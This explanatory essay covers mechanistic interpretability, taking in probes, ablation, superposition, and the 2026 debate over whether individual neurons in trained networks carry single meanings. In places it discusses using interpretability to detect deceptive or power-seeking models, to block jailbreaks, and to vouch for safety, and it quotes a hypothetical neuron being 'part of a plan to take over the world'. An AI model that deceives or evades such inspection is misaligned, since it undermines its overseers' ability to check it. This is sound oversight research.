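# Governing neural networks from the inside: mechanistic interpretability and whether trained networks can be taken apart cleanly

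## What is inside a neural network, and what governing it would require

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another, using a very large set of adjustable values that training tunes on examples. Neural networks power chatbots, image recognition and the prediction of protein structures. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained network arrives at its outputs. Researchers try to divide the network into parts and work out what each part does.

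People currently judge an AI system mostly by giving it tasks and looking at the results, and they retrain it when the results are bad. If researchers could separate a network into parts with clear roles, a developer or regulator could inspect the computation itself, change one part of it, and perhaps certify that the network does not contain something dangerous. These practical uses motivate much of the interest in mechanistic interpretability, but researchers disagree about whether trained networks can be separated in this way.

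### From input to output

The smallest working unit is the neuron. It takes several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. One common function replaces any negative sum with zero:

a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights, b is a constant offset (also counted as a weight), and a is the neuron's activation. Suppose a neuron has weights 2 and −1 and an offset of −1. Inputs of 1 and 0.5 give 2 − 0.5 − 1 = 0.5, so the activation is 0.5. Inputs of 0.2 and 0.5 give −1.1, so the activation is zero. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer become the inputs of the next. Without the nonlinear function, a stack of layers would reduce algebraically to a single weighted sum, so extra layers would add nothing.

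Weights, also called parameters, stay fixed once training ends, and the network uses the same weights for every input. Activations exist only while the network processes a particular input, so a description of the weights is not a description of the activations, or the reverse.

Language models use a design called the transformer. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns each token a list of numbers, often several thousand long. This list is the residual stream: a shared running state to which every layer adds something. Leaving out a rescaling step, each layer makes two additions:

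x ← x + attention(x)
x ← x + MLP(x)

Attention moves information between tokens. For each position in the text, units called attention heads score that position and every earlier one, convert the scores into proportions that sum to one, and use those proportions to add a weighted blend of information from the scored positions. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a block of ordinary neurons that works on each position separately. After the last layer, one more multiplication turns the running state at the final position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks a token, appends it to the text, and runs the network again.

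In the prompt "The capital of France is", the word "is" carries no information about France on its own. Attention has to bring that information to the final position, and something before the output has to turn it into a high probability for "Paris". Although a transformer is built from blocks, every layer adds to the same running state, so almost any component can affect almost any later one.

### Why nobody writes the algorithm

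The weights start out random. During training the network receives a stretch of text and produces probabilities for the next token, and the training software compares these with the token that really came next. The penalty, or loss, is L = −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gave to the right token. At p = 0.25 the loss is about 1.39, and at p = 0.5 it falls to about 0.69. Calculus then supplies, for every weight at once, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. Gradient descent moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

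w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η is the step size. Developers repeat this update over an enormous amount of text. Later rounds of training use the same kind of update with other scores, such as people's ratings of whole answers.

No one ever specifies a procedure for recalling capitals. The loss depends on outputs, so two sets of weights that give the same outputs get the same loss, however tidy or tangled their workings. (Some developers add a mild penalty on large weights, but this is far from a requirement that weights be legible.) *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review by 29 researchers from AI companies, universities and non-profits, notes that developers need only design the training process and almost never understand the mechanisms that result. One of its examples is a small transformer that learned modular addition, the arithmetic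 of clock faces. Researchers worked out only afterwards that the network used a method built from Fourier transforms, the mathematics of waves, rather than adding and carrying as a person would.

In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei writes that AI systems are "grown more than they are built", a phrase he borrows from his colleague Chris Olah. Amodei runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He contrasts these systems with ordinary software, such as a food-delivery app that lets customers tip the driver because a programmer added that feature.

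The owner of a trained network can inspect everything inside it. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* bases its case partly on this access, though the company has a commercial interest in the field. Researchers can see all the weights and activations and repeat any experiment as often as their budget allows, which biologists cannot do with a brain. But they lack a way to make sense of the billions of numbers.

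### Two basic tools

Sharkey and colleagues describe two ways to study a network. Researchers can split the network into components, guess what each one does and test the guess, starting over if it fails. Or they can start from a concept, such as deception, and search the activations for something that corresponds to it. Probes are used mostly in the second approach, and ablation is used in both.

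A probe is a simple classifier that detects a chosen property from activations. The blog Astral Codex Ten explains the idea with an imaginary network of three neurons. A researcher runs it on text about cats in various contexts and averages the activations, getting perhaps [0.8, 0, 0.35], which defines a direction in three-dimensional space. To check a new text, the researcher multiplies its activations by the matching numbers in the cat direction and adds the products. A text with activations of [0.6, 0.1, 0.3] scores 0.585 and one with [0, 0.9, 0.1] scores 0.035, so the first is more likely to be about cats. In practice, researchers usually train the classifier on examples labelled as having or lacking the property, and the space has thousands of dimensions.

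Probes take little compute and often work, but they can only find concepts that somebody thought to label. They also don't show whether the model uses the information they find, since information can be present in the activations without anything downstream using it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) draws a parallel with neuroscience, where researchers can decode the category of a seen object from many parts of the human visual system, but only some of those signals predict how the person will categorise it. Language models likewise encode grammatical properties that their task does not require.

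Ablation addresses that gap. The researcher removes or silences a part, for instance by setting its activations to zero, and observes what the network can no longer do. In a related method called patching, the researcher replaces an activation with one from another run. For example, the researcher can save an activation from "The capital of Italy is", insert it while the network processes "The capital of France is", and see whether the answer changes from Paris to Rome. If it does, that activation matters to the difference between the prompts. Sharkey and colleagues note that the experiment reveals nothing about what the prompts have in common, such as the fact that the answer is a city.

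Interventions like these show that a part is relevant, but not what it does. Hu and colleagues give the example of the zebra finch. Briefly silencing one song region of the bird's brain disrupts singing at once, yet the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The results differ because the sudden silencing also disturbs circuits downstream. Similarly, when researchers ablate an attention head in a language model, later components partly compensate, by an amount that varies from input to input. A small effect therefore does not prove that the part was inactive. The size of the effect in a patching experiment can also depend on how the researcher corrupted the input and which score they measured.

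### Reading, changing, vouching

Governing a network's internals consists of three tasks. Reading means finding out what the model represents as it works, for example whether it represents the current conversation as a test. Changing means altering something inside the model so that its behaviour changes as predicted, with few side effects. Vouching means giving other people good reason to believe that something harmful is absent.

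The jobs differ greatly in difficulty. Sharkey and colleagues think that some useful reading of networks is already feasible. A crude detector that cannot distinguish a model recognising deception in a text from a model engaging in deception would still flag the deceptive model, and an evaluator could then investigate. They are less confident about changing networks. Editing a piece of knowledge is harder than deleting it, and either may require isolating the mechanism that holds it, but knowledge and capabilities may be "part of large mechanisms that overlap with each other".

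The review discusses enumerative safety as a way to vouch for a model's safety. If researchers could list every component of a network, even rough descriptions might be enough to establish that none of them has to do with biological weapons, and so that the model probably could not teach anyone to make one. Mathematical proof would be stronger, but the review considers it well beyond current methods for large, general systems. In 2023, however, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told a committee of the UK House of Lords that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem. Sharkey and colleagues cite this as a false claim made to lobby against regulation.

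### What would count as a clean decomposition

A decomposition divides a network into parts and assigns each part a role. An ideal one would have five properties:

- It is complete: the parts together account for everything the network computes.
- It is faithful: it describes the computation that the network really performs, so it also predicts what happens when someone intervenes.
- It is simple enough for people, perhaps with software to help them, to understand and check.
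- It is unique: competent researchers using sound methods would arrive at the same parts.
- It is stable: the account still holds on inputs that nobody used in drawing it up.

Some of these are trivial to achieve without the others. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) includes the limiting case, in which a circuit (a set of connected parts that carries out one piece of the computation) serves as its own interpretation. That interpretation is complete and accurate but useless, and requiring simplicity rules it out. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) proposes measuring simplicity by description length, roughly the number of symbols needed to write the explanation down, and weighing it against faithfulness.

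Faithfulness and minimality are in tension. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a faithful circuit can be too large to understand, and that a minimal explanation may leave out variables that matter only on rare inputs. A researcher who wants to know how a model usually does something can accept that omission, but a safety inspector has to examine those rare inputs.

Many papers call a simplified circuit "faithful" if it gives nearly the same outputs as the full network on a set of test inputs. This does not establish that the circuit performs the same computation, since two programs can sort the same list by different methods and return identical results. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) sets a more demanding test for pieces of a network's weights. The pieces must sum to the original weights, as few as possible should matter for any one input, and those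 that matter must give the right output in combination with any selection of the others. If an input needs 12 pieces out of 1,000, those 12 must suffice whichever of the other 988 the researcher switches off. This excludes explanations that work only when some supposedly irrelevant piece is present.

Uniqueness is the most contested of the five. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) object to the assumption that a network has one true set of parts. Biologists can legitimately explain the same animal in terms of organs, cells or molecules, depending on what they want to know.

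How much of this list does each job need? A conventional program makes it easier to see. Suppose a bank decides on loans with these five lines:

```
1  over_limit = debt > 0.4 * income
2  flagged    = postcode in old_list
3  if over_limit or age < 18: refuse
4  else: approve
5  if over_limit: send debt-advice letter
```

The bank's program does not discriminate by postcode, because line 2, which sets `flagged`, is a leftover whose result no other line uses. An auditor who finds `flagged` in the computer's memory may still conclude that the bank does discriminate. The auditor has correctly read what the program represents but drawn the wrong conclusion about what it does, which is the standard mistake with probes. Reading requires a faithful account of one variable, not an inventory of the program. That account must also hold for the next applicant, and it must cover how the variable is used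 if the auditor wants to explain a decision.

Now the bank raises 0.4 to 0.5 in line 1 to be more lenient. Fewer applicants are refused, but fewer also get the debt-advice letter, which perhaps nobody intended. To predict these effects, the programmer must know every place that uses `over_limit`, but doesn't need to understand the age rule. Changing one behaviour requires a faithful, stable and complete account of one part and its connections, but not of the rest of the system.

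Certifying that postcodes never affect a decision requires checking every line. A sixth line that refuses flagged applicants on 29 February would make the certificate false, and no test on any other day would reveal it. The inspector needs an account that is complete, faithful and stable on unusual inputs, and simple enough for a person to work through. A description that covers 95% of what a network does may be enough for editing a single behaviour, but it cannot rule a behaviour out, because that behaviour could be in the missing 5%.

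Uniqueness matters least in the example. One programmer might group lines 1 and 3 under "credit policy" and another lines 1 and 5 under "debt handling", but both could still edit or certify the program. Disagreement becomes serious when two descriptions of a network do equally well on every available test but only one contains a harmful mechanism.

### Separability comes in degrees

The bank's program has parts because somebody wrote it in lines. For systems that nobody wrote, a notion of parts that allows imperfect boundaries is useful, and the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon supplied one in 1962. He imagined a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. Good but imperfect insulation separates the rooms, and flimsy partitions divide each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, after a few hours the cubicles within each room have nearly the same temperature,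 while the rooms still differ. After several days the whole building is nearly uniform.

Simon wrote the heat flows as a table of coefficients, with one entry for each pair of cubicles. Entries are large for neighbours in the same room and smaller than some small number ε for cubicles in different rooms. He called a system with such a table nearly decomposable. Each room, he said, behaves almost independently of the others over short periods and depends on them only in aggregate over long periods, so one thermometer per room is then enough and the individual cubicles can be ignored.

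Another of his examples shows how much separability helps. A safe has ten dials with a hundred settings each, which makes 100¹⁰ combinations, and a burglar trying them blindly needs about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right setting, the burglar can solve the dials one at a time, in about 500 attempts. Nobody can try all the combinations in a neural network either, so inspecting it part by part could save work in the same way.

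For a neural network, the corresponding table would record how much a disturbance in one part affects each of the others. Whether the network has parts then depends on how small ε is and how small it needs to be. Someone who wants to shift a model's tone can tolerate larger effects between parts than someone certifying that the model is safe. Small effects can also add up, since a thousand connections of strength 0.001 may together do as much as one connection of strength 1 if some input makes them all act in the same direction.

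Simon thought that complex systems in nature tend to be nearly decomposable because they evolve from smaller assemblies that are already stable. His reason may not apply to neural networks, because gradient descent adjusts all the weights together and does not have to finish one part before starting the next.

### The argument to test

The hope of governing AI systems through their internals depends on four claims:

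1. Governing a network requires parts that people can deal with separately.
2. Trained networks have such parts.
3. Current methods find them.
4. Knowing the parts makes it possible to predict the whole.

Williams and colleagues give philosophical support for the requirement that a network have identifiable parts. A mechanistic explanation identifies the entities and activities that produce a phenomenon, so anyone who has one knows where to intervene. The requirement is strongest for vouching for a network and weaker for reading its internal states, since a probe can be useful in a network that no one has taken apart.

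Better tools can find separable parts in a trained network only if the network has them. One complication is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them slightly overlapping directions. A more pessimistic view, the fractured entangled representation hypothesis, holds that current training methods split single concepts across disconnected parts of the network and mix unrelated concepts together.

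Even if the parts exist, the methods could also fail to find them. The 2025 review *Unboxing the Black Box* described research up to then as limited to toy models and small fragments of larger ones. A full list of parts might still not predict behaviour. When later components compensate for a missing one, the effect of removing two parts together may differ from the sum of the effects of removing each alone.

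Amodei is optimistic about most of this. He wants something like an MRI scan for AI that would probably catch tendencies to deceive or to seek power, along with many other faults, and he would "bet strongly" on having it within five to ten years. Anthropic's stated goal is that interpretability should reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Amodei also hopes that looking inside models could make it possible to block all jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model past its safeguards) and to establish what dangerous knowledge a model holds. Those last two tasks involve vouching for a model, which requires a near-complete catalogue of its features, and that was far off when he wrote. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in one medium-sized commercial model, but he believed that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, which would make the catalogue about 3% complete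 at best. Goodfire, which shares the ambition, concedes that "nobody knows exactly how much model behavior can be explained in the limit".

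## Whether single neurons carry single meanings

Neurons are the obvious first candidates for the parts of a network. Each produces a single number, which anyone with access to the network can record or set to zero. If every neuron responded to one recognisable thing, researchers would already have a list of parts.

In 2020 Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues published *Zoom In*, a study of InceptionV1, an image-recognition network Google built in 2014. Some of its neurons seemed to detect simple things such as curves. But one neuron in a later layer, number 4e:55, responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several seemingly unrelated things. Language models also have polysemantic neurons, which may fire on, say, six phrases with nothing obvious in common, although other neurons in these models may fire on little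 besides French text.

Polysemantic neurons make it hard to govern a network neuron by neuron. An inspector who sees 4e:55 fire can't tell whether the network has detected a cat or a car, and an engineer who silences it to remove one detector may damage the other. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) calls these neurons a roadblock for the original attempt to reverse-engineer InceptionV1, and reports that researchers attribute them to superposition.

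### Five features in two numbers

A network with 1,000 neurons that gives each concept its own neuron can represent at most 1,000 concepts. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* points out that recognising dogs properly already takes several concepts (a dog's face, an odd-looking dog). Superposition gets around the limit by assigning features to combinations of neurons, though these combinations overlap to some extent.

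*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) studies the effect in very small networks. Such a network receives one number per feature, compresses these into fewer numbers, and has to reconstruct the originals. In one case, it has to compress five features into two numbers.

Two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper, so each feature can have an arrow on the sheet. With two arrows at right angles, the network could carry two features perfectly and would lose the other three. If features are rarely active, training can find another solution, with five arrows spaced like the corners of a pentagon, 72 degrees apart. To store an input, the network adds up the arrows of the active features. To read out feature j, it measures how far the resulting point lies along arrow j:

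readout of j = x₁ cos θ₁ⱼ + x₂ cos θ₂ⱼ + … + x₅ cos θ₅ⱼ

Here xᵢ is the strength of feature i and θᵢⱼ is the angle between arrows i and j. The cosine of 72° is 0.31 and the cosine of 144° is −0.81, which gives these readouts for arrows of length one:

| Feature read out | Only feature 1 active | Features 1 and 3 active |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| 3 | −0.81 | 0.19 |
| 4 | −0.81 | −0.50 |
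| 5 | 0.31 | −0.50 |

When only feature 1 is active, the network can clean up the result easily. It adds a small negative offset of −0.31 to every readout and replaces negative sums with zero. Features 2 to 5 all drop to zero and feature 1 remains, at 0.69. (Making the arrows about 1.2 times as long, and scaling the offset to match, brings it back to 1.)

In the second column, features 1 and 3 are active, but the only feature recovered is feature 2, which is absent. The two active features point in nearly opposite directions and mostly cancel, but both point partly towards feature 2, which lies between them. Feature 2 therefore has a readout of 0.62, while features 1 and 3 each have 0.19, which the offset removes. When neighbouring features such as 1 and 2 are active together, the same offset recovers both exactly. Of the ten possible pairs, the five neighbouring pairs are recovered correctly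 and the other five each produce a feature that isn't there.

So the scheme works only when features are rarely active together. If each of the five is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more are active together on about one input in a thousand, a small drawback given the three extra features. At 30%, this happens on nearly half of inputs.

A real network might have 4,096 dimensions, where two random directions typically overlap by about 0.016, compared with 0.31 or more in the pentagon. Very many directions can therefore fit with little interference between any two, but the interference adds up when many features are active at once. A hundred active features would disturb a readout by about 0.16 if the overlaps had random signs, and by about 1.6, more than the signal itself, if they all had the same sign.

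### An observation and an explanation

Superposition and polysemanticity can each occur without the other, though the terms are often used interchangeably. A neuron is polysemantic if it appears to an observer to respond to several unrelated features. Superposition is the claim that a network stores more features than it has dimensions.

A network might have two neurons and two features, where feature A raises both neurons by one, and feature B raises the first by one and lowers the second by one. Each neuron responds to both features because the feature directions do not line up with individual neurons, so each would look polysemantic to anyone studying it alone. But the two directions are at right angles, and there are as many neurons as features, so there is no superposition.

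Superposition can also occur without polysemantic neurons. A transformer's residual stream, which consists of numbers rather than neurons, can hold more features than it has dimensions by storing them in overlapping directions, yet the neurons that read from it may each respond to a single feature. Polysemantic neurons are therefore neither necessary for superposition nor proof of it. Most of the field still treated them as a sign of superposition and turned to methods such as sparse autoencoders, which search for features in combinations of neurons.

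### The V-shaped neuron

Cammarata, who helped make the cat-and-car neuron famous, has changed his mind about it. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay he published at Goodfire on 15 October 2026, argues that the field misread its classic evidence and that most neurons can be understood directly. He labels the essay a working hypothesis.

He went back to the images that excite 4e:55 and looked for a single thing they might share. After a few seconds he answered that it was a V shape, which appears in the pointed face of a cat and the front of a car seen at an angle. The neuron's other responses fit this answer. It fires for fox faces and V-shaped flames, as IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports, and rounded shapes push its activation the other way. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it fires for pool tables but not for a dobermann's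 face or a snail's shell.

Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, the new version clarifies that neuron 4e:55 still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as the underlying feature. This is a weaker claim than saying the neuron detects only V shapes, because it allows that the neuron may prefer some V-shaped things over others.

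The essay's evidence from InceptionV1 as a whole is stronger than its reinterpretation of one neuron. When researchers first studied the network's last layer, they found almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata blames flaws in the architecture that made the later layers learn badly, and weak tools that made the result look worse. He trained versions of the same size on the same data, adding other people's architectural improvements for helping deep layers learn. He judges 99 to 100% of last-layer neurons in the improved network easy to interpret. If a shortage of neurons had forced unrelated concepts together, the improved network should still have mixed them, since it had no more neurons and the same things to learn.

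Cammarata also trained the network at sizes spanning a factor of 300 and found it broadly legible at every size. In small versions one neuron covers many kinds of car, and in large ones separate neurons cover specific kinds. This counts against the idea that networks represent unrelated things with the same neuron when they have too few neurons, but the result depends on what counts as a legible neuron. A coarse category is easier to fit to a mixed set of images, and Cammarata, who favours the hypothesis that single neurons carry single meanings, judged whether the categories made sense. An independent group could repeat the test with raters who don't know which network each neuron comes from.

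His remaining argument about InceptionV1 concerns a circuit he and Olah found in 2019, in which a car detector appeared to spread its signal over a set of dog neurons in the next layer. *Zoom In* presented this as superposition, with the network storing "car" in a combination of dog neurons for later neurons to read out. The pentagon scheme needs this readout, because the stored feature is useless without it. Cammarata now reports that nothing in the network reads the combination. He knows of no other published circuit of this shape, which is surprising if superposition is as common as people assumed, though few people may have looked.

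### How a neuron acquires offshoots

Cammarata attributes most of what still looks polysemantic to a process he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron extends from its first response to neighbouring ones, and then from those to others. One language-model neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and later responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". These responses would seem unrelated to someone who examined the neuron only at the end of training. When Cammarata retrains the original InceptionV1 and follows the neurons that are hardest to interpret, he sees them extend to neighbouring responses in the same way.

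Other neurons seem to mix meanings only because the observer has missed what their inputs have in common. One neuron in a frontier language model fired mostly on "pr", but also on seemingly random strings in web addresses and on some Bengali. The strings were in Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits, and they contained "pr" words when decoded. The Bengali also fit the pattern once it was translated.

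Zvi Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything*, a long commentary on the essay, quotes the essay's list of reasons why a neuron might look polysemantic. The tools or the explanations drawn from them may be poor, the network may have learned badly, or the neuron may have branched out in related directions. Superposition is last on the list, and Cammarata thinks it explains little or nothing of what he has seen.

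His position doesn't require every neuron to match an English noun. In a passage quoted in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, he now thinks of neurons as "control flow", where what matters is what a neuron lets through and keeps out. He would treat a neuron with two or three meanings as having a few grouped meanings, reasoning that the network treats them as similar. That is a reasonable research attitude, but it makes the claim that neurons are clean harder to refute.

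### What the audits counted

From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood.

A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. The neurons described earlier replace negative sums with zero, so they have only one sign to study. Many current language models, including Qwen's, use neurons that compute two weighted sums and multiply them:

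activation = SiLU(gate sum) × up sum

SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and shrinks large negative ones to nearly zero. For a gate sum of 3, SiLU gives about 2.86, so an up sum of 2 produces an activation of 5.7 and an up sum of −2 produces −5.7. For a gate sum of −3, SiLU gives only −0.14, so either up sum produces an activation near zero. The neuron multiplies its activation by a fixed list of numbers and adds the result to the residual stream, so strong positive and strong negative activations push the stream in opposite directions.

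Studying the poles separately makes sense because they have opposite effects. But a neuron whose positive and negative poles have unrelated functions can then count as clean at both. If 90% of poles were clean and the two poles of a neuron were independent, both would be clean in only 81% of neurons, and many of those neurons would have two functions.

The audits tested whether the contexts in which a pole fires amount to one job. As Cammarata notes in a footnote, the result depends on which activations are considered too weak to count. A neuron for the *Titanic* fires strongly on text about the ship, but more weakly on other voyages and steam engines. The auditing tool also made mistakes because it looked only at the text before each activation. It listed unrelated jobs for the *Titanic* neuron, which was often detecting that the word "boat" came next. In small samples that he examined more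 closely, counting only strong activations, Cammarata puts the share that are not arbitrary mixtures closer to 97%. He included an overall score because early reviewers felt lost without one, but he asks readers not to rely on it too heavily.

News reports compare these figures with much lower ones from 2023. That year, Cammarata's project at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons in GPT-2 XL interpretable by its most generous measure, and Anthropic gave the median neuron in a one-layer language model 0 out of 14 points. *I Can See Everything* warns that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. The warning is right, because the models, units and tests all differ.

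The comparison is fairer for GPT-2 XL because the network is the same. Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata returned to the model and now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 of its 307,200 neurons have one main meaning. The sample's margin of error is only about four percentage points, but the test changed. In the 2023 project, GPT-4 wrote a description of each neuron and used it to predict the neuron's activations, and the score measured how well the predictions matched the real activations. A person can correctly say that a neuron is about boats and still predict badly how strongly it will fire on each word of a passage. The rise from 1.7% to 70% therefore reflects some mixture of better tools and an easier test, and nobody has separated the two by running today's tools on the old test.

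### When a broad description explains something

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". According to IBTimes UK, he complained that its definition of a neuron with a single meaning is too loose, and that several of its examples still look polysemantic to him.

He has a point, because any collection of things shares some description. Cats and cars are both "things people photograph". A description has to do more than cover the known responses, and an invented example in Hyperdimensional helps show what else it must do. In the example, a neuron fires for red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles, parts for racing bicycles, warships, cigarette-wrapping machines and insulin. These seem unrelated, but Italy produces all of them.

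A researcher can test whether "made in Italy" is the neuron's meaning or just a label that fits the original examples. If the description is right, the neuron should also fire for Italian coffee machines, which nobody used to come up with it, but not for Japanese sports cars or Spanish tiles. Changing "a shotgun from Brescia" to "a shotgun from Birmingham" should reduce the activation. Any later parts of the network that use the neuron should do so for things that depend on Italian origin, such as predicting "Milan". If the neuron fires just as strongly for Spanish tiles, the description only labels the original examples.

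A good description of a neuron must also exclude the inputs that don't activate it, which matters as much as covering those that do. Suppose a neuron fires on 100 of 10,000 images, and those 100 all show cat faces or car fronts. "V shape" might fit 95 of them, but if it also fits 900 images on which the neuron doesn't fire, then anyone using it to predict when the neuron fires would be wrong for about nine in ten of the images it fits. "Cat face or car front" would be the better description, though less neat.

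The V-shape reading of 4e:55 does fairly well by these standards. It covers pool tables and flames, and it excludes the dobermann, an animal whose face lacks the point. Most important, round shapes lower the activation, which we would have no reason to expect if we knew only that the neuron responds to cats and cars. A graded experiment would settle the matter, using drawings of cars whose fronts range from pointed to round and cats altered in the same way. If shape accounts for nearly all of the change in activation and the kind of object for almost none, the neuron has one meaning. If cats and cars still activate it well above the level for equally pointed fences and roofs, the revised essay's wording is accurate, and an inspector still has to know that the neuron responds to cats in particular.

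The "pr" neuron passes more convincingly, because its description implied something about the encoded strings that Cammarata could check by decoding them. The "iy" neuron does worse, because although its history explains how "do it yourself" came to share a neuron with "iy", the description "iy, and whatever grew out of it" can't be used to predict the next offshoot. Recursive generalization makes such a neuron easier to understand but doesn't give it a single meaning. That may be enough for someone reading the network, since a short list of related responses is still usable, but an engineer who wants to remove one of those responses still has the same problem.

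### From single meanings to a few modes

On 10 November, Goodfire published the technical companion promised in the essay, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, 2026). The team studied a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. For each neuron, they traced which earlier neurons drive it and how later neurons use its output, then grouped its activity into modes, each with a distinct role in the computation. They report that most neurons have either one mode or one that matters overwhelmingly more than the rest, but they also say outright that some are genuinely polysemantic. A neuron for Colorado, for example, has a dominant mode and a rare second mode for tornadoes.

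This goes some way to meet Nanda's objection, because it replaces a judgement about whether things seem related with a test of what the network does with them. The paper also puts its descriptions to work. Software agents write a description of each neuron, and other models use it to make predictions:

- Given a passage of text, a judge model can tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron fires in it, when the alternative is random text.
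- Predicted activations, used in place of the real ones where the neuron fires strongly, repair 73% of the repairable damage from ablating it.
- Models can write text that makes the neuron fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The last result is the hardest to get by mere relabelling, since it requires inventing new cases. The 95% is less impressive than it sounds, because random text rarely has anything to do with a given neuron and so is fairly easy to tell apart from text on which the neuron fires. The rarer the neuron's firing, the larger the share of flagged passages that are false alarms. If a neuron fires in one passage in a thousand and the judge is wrong 5% of the time, whether or not the neuron fires, a monitor built this way would flag about 950 passages correctly and 50,000 wrongly in every million.

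Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to the residual stream instead of what makes them fire. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic on 23 November, they report that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One of their neurons, in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, is active both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. It adds "John" in both cases, although it looks polysemantic from its inputs. An earlier automated description, based on when the neuron fires, doesn't mention the name.

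The 1% does not confirm Cammarata's 90%, because Shone and Dunlap counted how often a single contribution blends two concepts. A neuron could pass this test while doing different jobs on different occasions. Even a neuron that is easy to interpret is not necessarily a safe place to intervene. The John neuron in their example has one meaning, but an engineer who silenced it to make the model worse at password cracking might also make it worse at scripture. Intervening on facts is also difficult. Shone and Dunlap found that it usually takes changes to many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, although those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

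### A complete list of neurons would not be a complete account

Nanda's other objection would hold even if every neuron had a clear label. According to Hindustan Times, he worries that researchers can understand some of what a neuron does but will find it hard to guarantee that they have the complete picture. In his deliberately silly example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a representation of socks. Descriptions of individual neurons may not reveal what a combination of them means, so anyone vouching for the network would have to study how neurons act together.

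Cammarata answers that understanding accumulates, because each neuron researchers explain constrains the explanations of the neurons connected to it, as each solved word in a crossword constrains the others. He adds that larger models have narrower neurons, which are easier to recognise. He suggests that explaining the whole network may prove easier than picking out a fuzzy concept such as deception, though nobody has yet explained a whole large language model in this way. Cammarata also suggests that studying a network's own mechanisms might be most of what interpretability needs, but he labels this idea highly speculative.

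A description of strong activations can be far from complete. In the companion paper, Tigges and colleagues silenced the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the model's expert blocks and found that the loss rose by only 2.9%. (The model is a mixture of experts: it contains many alternative MLP blocks, and a router chooses a few for each token.) The model's performance therefore depends mostly on a small minority of activations, which are the ones the descriptions cover best. Other research also supports the view that neurons are a compact way to describe a computation. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders provide.

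A small average rise in loss can, however, include large rises on a few tokens. On a model with a loss of 2, a rise of 2.9% is 0.058, which would lower the probability of the right token by about 6% if it were spread evenly. The same average would result if 99% of tokens were unaffected and the loss on the remaining 1% rose by 5.8, making the right token about 330 times less likely. An inspector would most want to examine those rare tokens.

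The count of neurons is also less favourable in other models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a post from little-known researchers, measured how many neurons 23 open models needed on each token to keep the rise in loss within the same 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. For the Qwen model that Goodfire tested, the group calculates that the companion paper's rule keeps about 18% of neurons, rather than 7.8%, once the count includes an always-on expert block that the paper left untouched.

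The same group found that the router partly explains why neurons look clean. In two mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked unusually selective only on the tokens that the router sent them, and grouping tokens with a simple clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. A neuron may appear to have a single meaning only because an earlier step has filtered out inputs that would reveal others. inneratom-ai has not run this check on the model that Goodfire tested, where routing depends much less on what the token is, and its test of the 90% figure is still to come.

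## Splitting activations into a dictionary of features

Between the first doubts about neurons and the neuron results of 2026, much of the field looked for directions in the activations, like the arrows in the pentagon example, instead of studying neurons. If each feature has its own direction, a list of those directions is a list of the network's parts. The main tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder (SAE).

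### Features as directions

According to the linear representation hypothesis, a network represents each feature as a direction, the distance along that direction gives the feature's strength, and the activations are the sum of whatever features are active:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here x is the list of activations, b is a constant offset, dᵢ is the direction of feature i (with length one) and fᵢ is its strength. With superposition, there are more directions than numbers in x.

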